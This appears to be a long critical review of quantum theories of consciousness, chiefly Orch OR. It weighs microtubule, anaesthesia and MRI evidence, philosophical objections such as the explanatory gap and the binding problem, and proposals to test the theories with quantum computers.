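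Babcock and colleagues calculated that the darkest collective states would take tens of seconds to lose their energy if they lost it only as light. But their model also includes other routes of energy loss. They assumed that these routes would drain a tryptophan in water in about 0.3 nanoseconds, and they applied the same rate to every collective state, so no state in the model would last for seconds.

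It is also unclear what would excite the tryptophans in a brain, since heat almost never does. Babcock and colleagues suggest that the very faint light cells give off when reactive forms of oxygen damage their molecules could do so, but they acknowledge that the link between metabolism, this light and tryptophan networks "remains far from clear". Even an adequate source of ultraviolet light would not produce the displaced nuclei that Orch OR needs.

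### Resonances

The resonances that Bandyopadhyay's group reported are closer to what the current version of Orch OR describes, since Hameroff and Penrose took the theory's faster timescale from them. Ma and Wang describe patterns that repeat from kilohertz to terahertz frequencies, with three groups of peaks that each contain three smaller peaks. Bandyopadhyay's group later stimulated microtubules in cultured neurons at their resonant frequencies and reported changes in the neurons' firing. It also reported that megahertz and gigahertz oscillations in microtubules matched the firing of the same neuron, and of other neurons, better than membrane voltages did.

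If these results hold up, they would matter to neuroscience whether or not the oscillations are quantum, because standard models give microtubules no direct role in electrical signalling. But the oscillations may well be classical. At 10 megahertz, one quantum of vibration has about 650,000 times less energy than $kT$, so heat alone keeps hundreds of thousands of quanta in the vibration. A simple classical oscillator would also respond to a weak signal exactly as a quantum one would. Showing that the oscillations are quantum would require evidence of something a classical vibration cannot do, such as interference between two states.

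All seven papers that Ma and Wang cite for the resonances come from Bandyopadhyay's own group, and Ma and Wang conclude that others still have to establish whether the effects are stable and reproducible. Sergi and colleagues write that experiments have already found coherence in microtubules lasting between a millionth and a ten-thousandth of a second. Echternach (2026), in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, is also hopeful about quantum effects in microtubules, but argues that researchers still need to measure decoherence times there directly before assigning these effects any function.

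### Do anaesthetics share one target?

Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it is needed. The rule holds over several orders of magnitude of potency, for molecules that have little else in common. It suggests that anaesthetics act through weak physical forces in an oily region rather than by matching the shape of a receptor.

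In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025), Wiest argues that anaesthetics act in the oily pockets of tubulin, the protein that forms microtubules. He also notes that the effective dose of a given anaesthetic varies little between species, although their ion channels differ, and that doses of different anaesthetics add up. Isoflurane strongly enhances the receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and cyclopropane hardly affects them, yet half a dose of each together works like a full dose of either. In 2008 Edmond Eger and colleagues found that no ion channel or combination of channels could explain the whole pattern, and they did not rule out microtubules.

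This is a puzzle for the view that anaesthetics work through a few ion channels, but it doesn't point to tubulin in particular. The correlation with oil suggests that anaesthetics bind to oily sites, which are found in many proteins and in cell membranes. These comparisons also usually use the dose that stops an animal from moving when it is hurt. That movement depends largely on the spinal cord, so anaesthetics could share a target for immobility without sharing one for unconsciousness. Wiest also points out that the same vapours immobilise plants and single-celled organisms. He takes this as evidence that all these organisms share a target, but it could equally mean that the shared effect has little to do with consciousness.

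Receptor studies give a more complicated picture. Isoflurane prolongs the inhibitory signals that GABA produces, and mutations in the GABA-A receptor can weaken the drug's effect, according to *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* (2026). Isoflurane also opens a calcium channel, the type 1 ryanodine receptor. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) reports that mice resist the anaesthetic if their version of this channel does not respond to it. Defects in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, change sensitivity to inhaled anaesthetics in worms and mice. However, *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) cautions that this does not establish one mechanism for all anaesthetics.

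Different drugs also depend on different parts of the brain. Damage to a small region of the hypothalamus makes animals more sensitive to isoflurane but not to propofol, pentobarbital or ketamine, according to *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* (2025). Those three are normally injected, so Wiest could still argue that inhaled anaesthetics share a single target. He accepts that GABA receptors contribute to isoflurane's effect, and suggests that such contributions explain why some drugs deviate from the line that Meyer and Overton found.

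### Eight rats and a microtubule drug

If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might make an animal harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in Wiest's laboratory with epothilone B, a cancer drug that reaches the brain, and reported the results in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They put eight male rats, one at a time, into a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and recorded how long each took to lose its righting reflex. Each rat had three to six sessions before its first dose of the drug and eight to eleven after it. They injected the rats after every session, usually with the solvent alone, and the people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

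After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex ($p = 0.0016$), and seven of the eight slowed down. A two-sided permutation test that compared each rat only with itself could not give a p-value below 2/256, or about 0.008, because there are only $2^8 = 256$ ways to swap "before" and "after" within eight rats. The published value presumably comes from a test that shuffled results between rats. A value of 0.008 would still be significant, but whatever the p-value, the effect of the drug can't be separated from the effect of time, because every drug session came after every control session.

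The time between sessions matters because rats can become tolerant to isoflurane. Over about 70 days, Khan and colleagues repeatedly anaesthetised four other rats that never received epothilone B. These rats also took 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness in their late sessions than in their early ones.

Khan and colleagues argue that tolerance cannot explain their main result. The untreated rats slowed over a much longer period, whereas the treated rats had their last session at most 22 days after the first dose. Before the drug, the treated rats had been getting faster by 1.3 seconds a day. Sessions were more frequent after the drug, at one every two days, so the researchers looked at earlier pairs of sessions that were also two days apart. Those pairs suggested a slowing of 2.5 seconds a day, or 40 seconds over 16 days, which is less than the 69 seconds they observed. For the untreated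 rats, the same calculation showed them getting faster by 11.5 seconds a day. Neither daily estimate differed significantly from zero.

This answer is weaker than it looks because the estimate depends heavily on which sessions are included. After a 41-day break, the untreated rats had further sessions every two to three days and slowed by 4.5 seconds a day, exactly the same rate as the treated rats after the drug. At that rate, 16 days would add 72 seconds, which is the whole effect. However, the untreated rats already had a long history of anaesthesia, so their rate may not apply to the treated ones. The main result also shrinks without eight outlying sessions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is then 13 to 43 seconds, and tolerance of 40 seconds could account for nearly all of the difference.

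Randomly assigning rats to receive either the drug or the solvent alone, and comparing the two groups over the same weeks, would fix this problem. Until that is done, the experiment gives some reason to suspect that microtubules matter, but it doesn't support Khan and colleagues' claim to have established that isoflurane's action on microtubules is a cause of unconsciousness.

### Mice, patients and ordinary explanations

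In 2025, Li, You and colleagues followed up with experiments in mice, using other drugs that act on microtubules. Ma and Wang describe the results as broadly replicating and extending those in rats, and *Conscious active inference II*, from Wiest's laboratory, describes them as a dramatic confirmation. The mouse results make it less likely that the result in rats was only due to tolerance. Ma and Wang still ask for larger, preregistered studies in independent laboratories, and for negative results to be published too. An earlier experiment on tadpoles also found that microtubule-stabilising drugs interfered with an anaesthetic other than isoflurane.

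The human data come from breast cancer patients who had received taxanes, another class of microtubule-stabilising drugs, before surgery. Their blood pressure rose more when the surgeon made the first cut, and they needed more opioid painkillers than patients who had not received taxanes. But neither their heart rate nor the amount of anaesthetic they received differed significantly. Khan and colleagues admit that the patients' varied illnesses and drugs make firm conclusions difficult. Taxanes also penetrate the brain poorly and often damage nerves elsewhere in the body, which can cause pain. More pain would explain the larger rise in blood pressure and the greater need for opioids, even if taxanes did not change how easily the patients lost consciousness.

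Even a firm result would have non-quantum explanations. An anaesthetic that disrupted transport along microtubules could weaken signalling between neurons. Anaesthetics can also destabilise microtubules chemically. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* (2021) describes evidence that anaesthetics add phosphate groups to tau, a protein that helps hold microtubules together. A drug that stabilises microtubules might counteract this without affecting any quantum state.

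Khan and colleagues accept that their results may be compatible with classical theories of consciousness. They argue that the results still favour quantum theories, because those theories predicted a role for microtubules and classical theories made no prediction. They add that isoflurane's known effects on synapses seem to involve other proteins. The successful prediction is some evidence for quantum theories, but it followed from the claim that anaesthetics act on microtubules, which a person could accept without believing in quantum coherence.

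### A heartbeat in the MRI signal

In 2022 Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez reported what they took to be signs of entanglement in the brains of people in an MRI scanner. An ordinary scan detects hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water, whose spins rotate in step. Kerskens and López-Pérez used a pulse sequence designed to suppress this signal and leave one that depends on pairs of spins. In awake volunteers they saw small bursts of signal in time with the heartbeat, resembling the electrical response to each heartbeat that scalp electrodes record. The signal weakened when volunteers fell asleep, and in a later study its pattern correlated with participants' short-term memory.

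The signal they were looking for is a zero-quantum coherence. Two spins have four possible arrangements, ↑↑, ↑↓, ↓↑ and ↓↓, and this coherence is the off-diagonal entry $c$ of the density matrix that links ↑↓ with ↓↑. Such a coherence does not by itself mean that the spins are entangled. If $c$ is the only coherence present, the pair is entangled only when

$$|c| > \sqrt{p_{\uparrow\uparrow}\,p_{\downarrow\downarrow}}$$

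where each $p$ is the probability of that arrangement. Spins at body temperature are almost perfectly random, so each probability is close to one quarter and $c$ would have to exceed about one quarter. In a typical hospital scanner, the magnet favours one direction of spin by only about one part in 100,000, and the coherences that ordinary pulses can produce are of that size or smaller.

Kerskens and López-Pérez therefore borrow a further argument from proposals for testing whether gravity is quantum. If two quantum systems become entangled only through a third thing, the third thing cannot be classical. They treat the water's nuclear spins as the known quantum systems and some unknown brain process as the third thing. They reason that since their MRI sequence suppresses the ordinary signals, what remains must come from entanglement created by the brain process. This conclusion holds only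 if the sequence suppressed every ordinary signal.

Warren Warren, who has written on the theory of such signals, doubts this. According to Ma and Wang, he argues that the brain's pulsation and blood flow with each heartbeat could produce a signal of this kind. Spins in a liquid also influence one another over long distances through their combined magnetic field, and researchers have long known that this produces signals resembling zero-quantum coherence. He adds that small changes to the pulse sequence can create or remove the signal, which suggests an artefact. Kerskens and López-Pérez replied in 2023 that their controls were adequate and called for other centres to check the result.

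Wiest objects that Warren offered no classical account of the signal. Warren did name classical mechanisms, so Wiest must mean that nobody has shown in detail that they reproduce the recorded signal. That would be worth doing, but the burden of proof is on those who claim entanglement, since their argument works only if they rule out every alternative. The signal's link with sleep is also weak evidence for entanglement, because heart rate, blood flow and breathing change too when people fall asleep.

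Ma and Wang found no independent, peer-reviewed confirmation of the signal as of April 2026. They suggest running the same sequence on a container of inert material, which should produce no signal, and on people under deep anaesthesia. If the signal passed these tests, it would be an important discovery about the brain but would not support any particular theory. Kerskens and López-Pérez do not identify the brain process involved, and the experiment gives no reason to think the process takes place in microtubules.

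### Testing the link to experience

Supporters have proposed experiments that come closer to testing the third claim. Khan and colleagues suggest shining light into the brains of living animals and looking for a microtubule resonance that weakens under anaesthesia. Ma and Wang would record such signals together with brain waves. Either experiment would improve on test-tube measurements, but a signal that faded under anaesthesia might still be a by-product. Anaesthetics also change blood flow, temperature and metabolism, and picrotoxin reduces energy transfer in microtubules even though it is not an anaesthetic.

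A better test would change the quantum effect without disturbing the microtubules' normal functions. Epothilone B cannot do this because it changes the microtubule itself. Gassab and Craddock's simulations suggest that removing a particular tryptophan from every tubulin would raise the quantum yield by about 3.5 per cent. The tubulin of the parasite that causes sleeping sickness naturally lacks this tryptophan. If experience depended on the tryptophan network, animals with tubulin altered in this way might respond differently to anaesthetics. Experimenters would first have to show that the altered microtubules still assembled and carried cargo normally. In *What is quantum biology?*, Scholes and Fleming (2026) write that the proposed role of microtubules in consciousness "awaits experimental verification". Gregory Scholes was the senior author of the energy-migration study with Kalra, Hameroff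 and Penrose.

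## If the brain did use quantum effects, would that explain experience?

Suppose several laboratories confirmed that tubulins in thousands of neurons stay entangled for 25 milliseconds, and that this joint state disappears whenever an anaesthetic takes effect. That would solve the noise problem, and neuroscientists would know of a quantum state that accompanies consciousness. They still wouldn't know why a collapse of that state in microtubules should feel like anything.

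In 1983 the philosopher Joseph Levine called the difficulty of explaining experience in physical terms the explanatory gap. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, argues that consciousness is almost alone in having such a gap. To explain genes, biologists had to find what stores hereditary information and passes it on. Once they had shown how DNA does so, nobody could sensibly ask why DNA is a gene, because a gene is just whatever stores and passes on that information. The same method works for abilities such as reporting a red light, but it leaves open the hard problem of why seeing the light feels like anything.

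Quantum effects in the brain would still leave experience unexplained. Chalmers allows that quantum randomness and long-distance correlations might help to explain how people make arbitrary choices or combine information, but he puts quantum processes "in the same boat as any other" when it comes to explaining experience. He makes the same point about Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem. A non-computable process might explain how mathematicians recognise truths, but not why recognising them comes with experience. Chalmers suspects that quantum theories appeal to people because of a "Law of Minimization of Mystery", by which consciousness and quantum mechanics are both mysterious, so perhaps they have a common source.

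Other critics doubt that the theories explain even the abilities. Patricia Churchland, who criticised Orch OR with Rick Grush in 1995, compared coherence in microtubules to "pixie dust in the synapses". The remark appears in Times Higher Education's *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?*, which raises the question of how coherence would help explain memories, hallucinations or the effects of attention. Abninder Litt and colleagues argued in 2006 that psychologists have found nothing about consciousness or mathematical thinking that needs a quantum explanation. Wiest disagrees, citing experiments on judgment. In one, many people who read a description of a woman named Linda think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Quantum probability reproduces this mistake, but Wiest concedes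 that classical networks might too.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies that there is a gap. He imagines a biologist who accepts a full account of reproduction and metabolism but insists that life itself remains unexplained, and he thinks Chalmers is making the same mistake. Chalmers answers in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that real vitalists doubted only whether physical processes could do what living things do, and biologists settled that by finding the processes. Neither position helps quantum theories. On Dennett's view, explaining the abilities is enough, and ordinary neurons may be all that explanation needs. Chalmers's view implies that no physical process, quantum or classical, closes the gap by itself.

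### The argument from unity

The best case for a quantum theory rests on the unity of experience. Separate neurons register an apple's colour and its shape, yet a person sees one red, round thing. Explaining this is the binding problem. Hagan and colleagues and Wiest argue that classical physics cannot solve it:

1. An experience is a single thing with many parts.
2. Its physical basis must therefore be a single thing too, whether or not anybody chooses to regard it as one.
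3. In classical physics, large objects are only convenient groupings of small ones.
4. An entangled system is a genuine whole.
5. The physical basis of experience is therefore an entangled system.

Wiest illustrates the third step with a tornado. A physicist who tracked every air molecule could predict all the damage without mentioning a tornado. William James made the same point about the brain in 1890, calling the grouping of molecules into a brain "a fiction of popular speech".

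Tegmark sees no problem here. A vibrating guitar string can be described point by point or as a sum of waves that each extend along its whole length, and he thinks thoughts are similar patterns spread across many neurons. Hagan and colleagues reply that the waves are only an approximation for an observer who cannot follow the forces travelling along the string. For an ideal string this is wrong, because the two descriptions contain the same information. Wiest gives a better reply, that the point-by-point description is always available and leaves nothing out, so the wave description is never needed.

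With entangled systems, a description of the parts does leave something out. Take two qubits in one of these states:

$$|\Phi^+\rangle=\frac{|00\rangle+|11\rangle}{\sqrt2}, \qquad |\Phi^-\rangle=\frac{|00\rangle-|11\rangle}{\sqrt2}$$

Any measurement on one qubit alone gives the same probabilities for $\Phi^+$ as for $\Phi^-$, but a joint measurement on both qubits can distinguish the two states every time, so the difference between them is a property of the pair. Experiments on particles kilometres apart have also ruled out the idea that each particle carries its own properties and influences others no faster than light.

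Entanglement therefore provides the kind of whole that the fourth step needs. The second step is weaker. A tornado is real and can do damage even though it consists of molecules, and an experience might likewise be a pattern of classical activity, with all the effects of that pattern. Chalmers observes that the physical basis of experience clearly has to be spread out in space, but that a classical system can be too.

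### Does an entangled state have the right boundaries?

Wiest combines the argument with panprotopsychism, the view that basic physical entities have properties that are not themselves conscious but can give rise to consciousness in the right arrangement. This view faces the combination problem. *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) follows Chalmers in dividing the problem into how one subject arises, how so many qualities arise, and how experience gets its complex structure. It argues that the holism of quantum systems is the key to solving it.

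For entanglement to explain why experience belongs to one subject, the entangled system would have to include what the person experiences and exclude everything else. But entanglement doesn't naturally stop at the skull, because decoherence entangles a warm brain with the blood, the skull and the air. If the microtubules were well isolated, the isolation would provide a boundary while it lasted, but nothing in the physics ensures that this boundary would enclose the processes behind sight and hearing and leave out the many that people never notice.

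Wiest answers that a conscious brain makes its irrelevant entanglements cancel out, and that each collapse then fixes the boundary of one conscious moment. But averaging over the surroundings hides interference without undoing the entanglement. Collapse doesn't provide the right boundary either, because in Orch OR it affects the whole entangled state. In Ma and Wang's description of the theory, when a person observes a particle in a superposition, the person's microtubules become entangled with the particle, and the combined system reaches the threshold and collapses. By that rule, the particle should be part of the subject.

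Wiest also suggests that a quantum theory could predict when one subject divides into two, as may happen in split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. But those fibres carry ordinary nerve impulses, which Koch and Hepp argued can transmit only classical information. If cutting them divides a person's experience, which philosophers dispute, the unity of experience seems to depend on classical signals, which is awkward for Wiest's view.

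### From one state to one experience

Even with the right boundaries, a single state need not mean a single experience. The two electrons of a helium atom are entangled, and hardly anyone thinks the atom has a unified point of view. Wiest agrees that entanglement is not enough, and says that experience occurs at collapse because only then does the holism of entanglement have physical effects.

Seeing an apple as definitely red and definitely round creates a further difficulty. Suppose that one system represents colour and another represents shape. The simplest state for this experience is $|\text{red}\rangle|\text{round}\rangle$, which is not entangled. An entangled state would look like this:

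$$a\,|\text{red}\rangle|\text{round}\rangle + b\,|\text{green}\rangle|\text{square}\rangle$$

When colour and shape are entangled, neither is definite. A collapse makes both definite but ends the entanglement. In Orch OR, each tubulin has a definite state after collapse, so the entanglement is gone when experience is supposed to occur. Wiest replies that a definite state is still a superposition when described in other terms. That is true, but redescribing each tubulin separately never turns an unentangled state into an entangled one. He could still say that the collapse itself provides the unity, because it settles all the tubulins together. He would then need a further argument to show that somebody experiences the results together.

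Alternatively, the qualities might belong to the joint state, as the difference between $\Phi^+$ and $\Phi^-$ does. *Quantum panprotopsychism and the combination problem* (2024) takes this view and concludes that the qualities of the whole would appear without any trace of the qualities of its parts. This would explain why people don't notice the qualities of their own particles. But damage to one region of the visual cortex can take away a person's colour vision and leave their ability to see shapes, which is hard to explain if colour and shape exist only as features of one indivisible state.

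### Can experience do anything?

Wiest argues that quantum theories can also explain how evolution could have favoured unified experience. If local interactions between neurons determine everything a person does, the unity of experience has no effect on behaviour, and evolution could not have selected for it. But an entangled state can do things that its separate parts cannot. Wiest notes that a standard classical model of memory with 100 neurons reliably stores only 15 or 20 patterns, and cites a quantum design whose capacity grows exponentially. Organisms with unified quantum states might therefore have outcompeted others, and Wiest adds the postulate that those states are conscious.

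This would explain why entangled brain states evolved, but not why they feel as they do. In Wiest's account the mental property never acts on physical ones, so his physics would predict exactly the same behaviour if burns felt pleasant and ripe fruit tasted foul. His theory therefore keeps the "massive cosmic coincidence" he criticises in classical theories, that fire hurts and ripe fruit tastes good. He accepts that we can still conceive of a physical copy of a person without any experience, but regards this as a less fundamental problem that comes from our incomplete knowledge.

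In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) start from the same puzzle and go further. They argue that things that are good for the body tend to feel good because organisms have some freedom to choose which of the states in a superposition they will experience. They contrast sex, which is usually pleasant and which they think involved a choice for most of human evolution, with childbirth, which is painful and did not. They suggest that the choice could escape notice because no computer could calculate the probabilities for a system of about 100 qubits, which has $2^{100}$ possible outcomes. However, the probabilities exist whether or not anybody can calculate them. If pleasant outcomes occurred more often than quantum mechanics allows, quantum mechanics would be wrong, and Neven and colleagues say they prefer to stay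 with the textbook version. Their puzzle also assumes that a feeling is separate from the accompanying brain process. If pain is that process, it has all of the process's effects.

### What a bridge principle would have to say

A bridge principle would be a rule linking kinds of physical state to kinds of experience. According to Chalmers, a complete set of such principles would specify which physical systems have experiences, which of their properties matter, and what experience each system has. A scientist could then work out from the physical facts about a brain that its owner was in pain and not seeing red. When Chalmers wrote, no theory made this possible.

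Chalmers thinks that the principles linking physical processes to experience might have to be basic laws, like those that relate electric charge to electric forces. Maxwell could not explain electromagnetism mechanically, so physicists accepted charge as fundamental, and they might do the same with experience. Chalmers's criticism of Orch OR is therefore milder than it first seems. He had taken Hameroff and Penrose to be explaining consciousness by quantum physics alone. When they made clear that they regard experience as fundamental, he called the proposal "intriguing and ambitious", but wrote that they had set aside the explanation of experience.

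Hameroff and Powell treat spacetime geometry as the single reality behind both matter and mind, and Penrose's collapse as the bridge between them. On this view, the qualities of experience are built into spacetime, and a collapse gives access to them. This specifies when experience occurs but not which geometry is experienced as red. Penrose's collapse rule can't supply the answer, because it depends on one number, the gravitational energy $E_G$. Two quite different patterns of tubulin with the same $E_G$ collapse after the same average time, and the rule gives no further information about either.

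To account for the unity of experience, Wiest proposes that the pattern of entanglement in a collapsing state corresponds to the experience's unified contents. Ma and Wang consider this an important step but find that it largely leaves open the particular quality of experiences, their emotional tone, and what they are about. *Quantum information in neural systems* (2021) instead identifies experience with the quantum information in the brain, because neither can be observed from outside. The comparison is imperfect. No measurement can completely reveal an unknown quantum state, but a physicist who prepared the state knows exactly what it is, and nobody can know another person's pain in that way.

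| Proposal | When experience occurs | What determines its quality |
|---|---|---|
| Orch OR | When gravity collapses a superposition in microtubules | Qualities in spacetime geometry, with no rule for which |
| Neven and colleagues | When a superposition forms | The structure of the superposition and the definite states reached, with no rule linking them to feelings |
| Collapse models based on integrated information theory | When the measure $\Phi$ is above zero | The "Q-shape" |

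The models in the last row give the most explicit rule, so a quantum computer could test them. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023) argues that if consciousness causes collapse, a universal quantum computer should fail at some point, because large computations would put distinct conscious states into superposition. But such a failure would show only that systems with a certain mathematical property collapse. The claim that those systems feel anything would still depend on integrated information theory.

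### Connecting a brain to a quantum computer

Neven, who works on quantum computers at Google, and his colleagues want to test the link to experience directly. Christof Koch, one of his co-authors, had joined Hepp in 2006 in arguing against quantum computation in the brain. Penrose's idea is that a conscious moment occurs when a superposition collapses, but Neven's group proposes that it occurs when one forms. They object that if collapse caused experience, measuring one of several entangled qubits would cause an experience in all of them, however far apart they were, and an experimenter could send Morse code faster than light. The objection works only if somebody at the other end can act on the experience, and nobody could in Wiest's version, because the mental property has no effect on the physical ones.

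Their rules for three qubits, which all start at 0, are unusually definite.

| Change from 000 | Experience |
|---|---|
| To 111 | None |
| To a superposition of 100, 010 and 001 | One of the three, with its quantum probability |
| First qubit unchanged, the other two in a superposition of 10 and 01 | 10 or 01 |
| Each qubit in its own superposition of 0 and 1 | Three separate experiences, each 0 or 1 |

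Neven and colleagues adopt the many-worlds view, so every alternative in a superposition occurs and each has its own experience. They say that entanglement determines which qubits share an experience, and that the amount of entanglement limits how rich the experience can be. But whether a state counts as a superposition depends on which states we call definite, and they let interactions with the surroundings decide that. The same interactions entangle the brain with the air around it, so they need some way to exclude the air from the brain's experience.

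The main experiment that Neven and colleagues propose would entangle a person's brain with a quantum computer. If the relevant brain system has $N$ possible basis states and the computer has $M$, the combined system has $N\times M$. A 50-qubit computer would add 50 bits to the description. The team predicts that the person would report richer experiences. They hope to learn which states go with which feelings by comparing those reports with measurements on the qubits.

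Nobody can build such a connection yet, and Neven and colleagues deliberately leave open which parts of the brain would serve as its qubits. They would first test whether two qubits can become entangled when connected only by a piece of biological material, such as a microtubule, a light-sensitive protein or a single neuron. They also plan to repeat the xenon experiment on fruit flies and on brain organoids, which are clumps of about 100,000 human neurons grown in a dish. These experiments could reveal quantum effects in living tissue, but flies and organoids can't describe what they feel.

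There is a problem with the main experiment too. The probability of anything that the person says depends only on the brain's own density matrix:

$$\rho_{\text{brain}} = \mathrm{Tr}_{\text{computer}}\,|\psi\rangle\langle\psi|$$

The right-hand side is the joint state averaged over everything in the computer. Once the brain and computer stop interacting, nothing an experimenter does to the computer changes this matrix. If that were possible, people could send signals faster than light. The reports can reveal only what the connection did to the brain, not entanglement as such, and even an ordinary electrode in the visual cortex can make people see flashes of light.

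A good control would be the same connection with its coherence destroyed, and neither the person nor the interviewer should know which one was in use. If people reported richer experiences only with the coherent connection, that would be strong evidence that the brain uses quantum coherence. Neuroscientists would also learn which quantum states precede which reports. But Wiest complains that a classical theory could only be a catalogue of physical states and the experiences that go with them, and this experiment would also produce a catalogue. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) asks how anyone could state or confirm laws linking physical states to experiences, and from whose perspective. Chalmers thinks we can do so using our own experience, other people's reports and a preference for simple laws, though without the certainty of a measurement that anyone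 can repeat.

### What physics can settle

The physical objections to Orch OR are therefore separate from the philosophical ones. If decoherence destroys superpositions in microtubules within a trillionth of a second, Orch OR is false, whatever explains experience. But Tegmark's calculation is no evidence that firing neurons explain experience any better than quantum effects would. Likewise, our failure to explain experience is no evidence that coherence lasts longer than calculated.

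Classical theories have the same gap. Francis Crick and Koch proposed in 1990 that groups of neurons firing in step 35 to 75 times a second are the basis of consciousness. Chalmers objects that this might explain how the brain binds information together, but not why bound information is felt. He says the same of Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a 2026 review, finds that classical approaches still have not explained how unified experience arises.

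Still, the two kinds of theory are not equally well supported. Neurons are known to fire in step, and researchers can study how their activity differs when people do and don't notice something. Quantum theories still have to establish that their mechanism exists. Gassab and colleagues point out that these theories also lack a link between events in microtubules and the brain activity that psychologists study. A quantum theory could make up for these disadvantages if it explained something about experience that classical theories cannot. The unity of experience is the best candidate, but the argument depends on the claim that a single experience needs an indivisible physical state, which classical theorists have no reason to accept.

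### What about computers?

Penrose and Neven both conclude that conventional computers cannot be conscious, but for different reasons. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, if it works, rules out quantum computers too, although Tegmark describes him as believing that only a quantum computer could simulate the brain. Penrose thinks a conscious machine would need the right kind of physical collapse, which no program can provide.

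Neven and colleagues argue, without relying on non-computability, that conventional machines "have become intelligent but may never become conscious", because their operations involve no superpositions. By their rule, a quantum processor with three entangled qubits has simple experiences, while a program that produces fluent text about feelings has none. But superpositions constantly form in the atoms of the chip that runs the program, so their conjecture implies that the chip has countless tiny experiences unconnected with what the program is doing.

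Chalmers holds the opposite view, that any system with the same detailed pattern of causes and effects as a brain would have the same experiences, whatever it was made of. This bridge principle is also unproven, but unlike Neven's argument, it doesn't depend on how long coherence lasts. If a neuron's firing turns out to be as classical as a transistor's switching, Neven's reasoning would imply that people, like computers, have no experiences. Since people do have experiences, the premise that experience requires quantum computation would have to be false.
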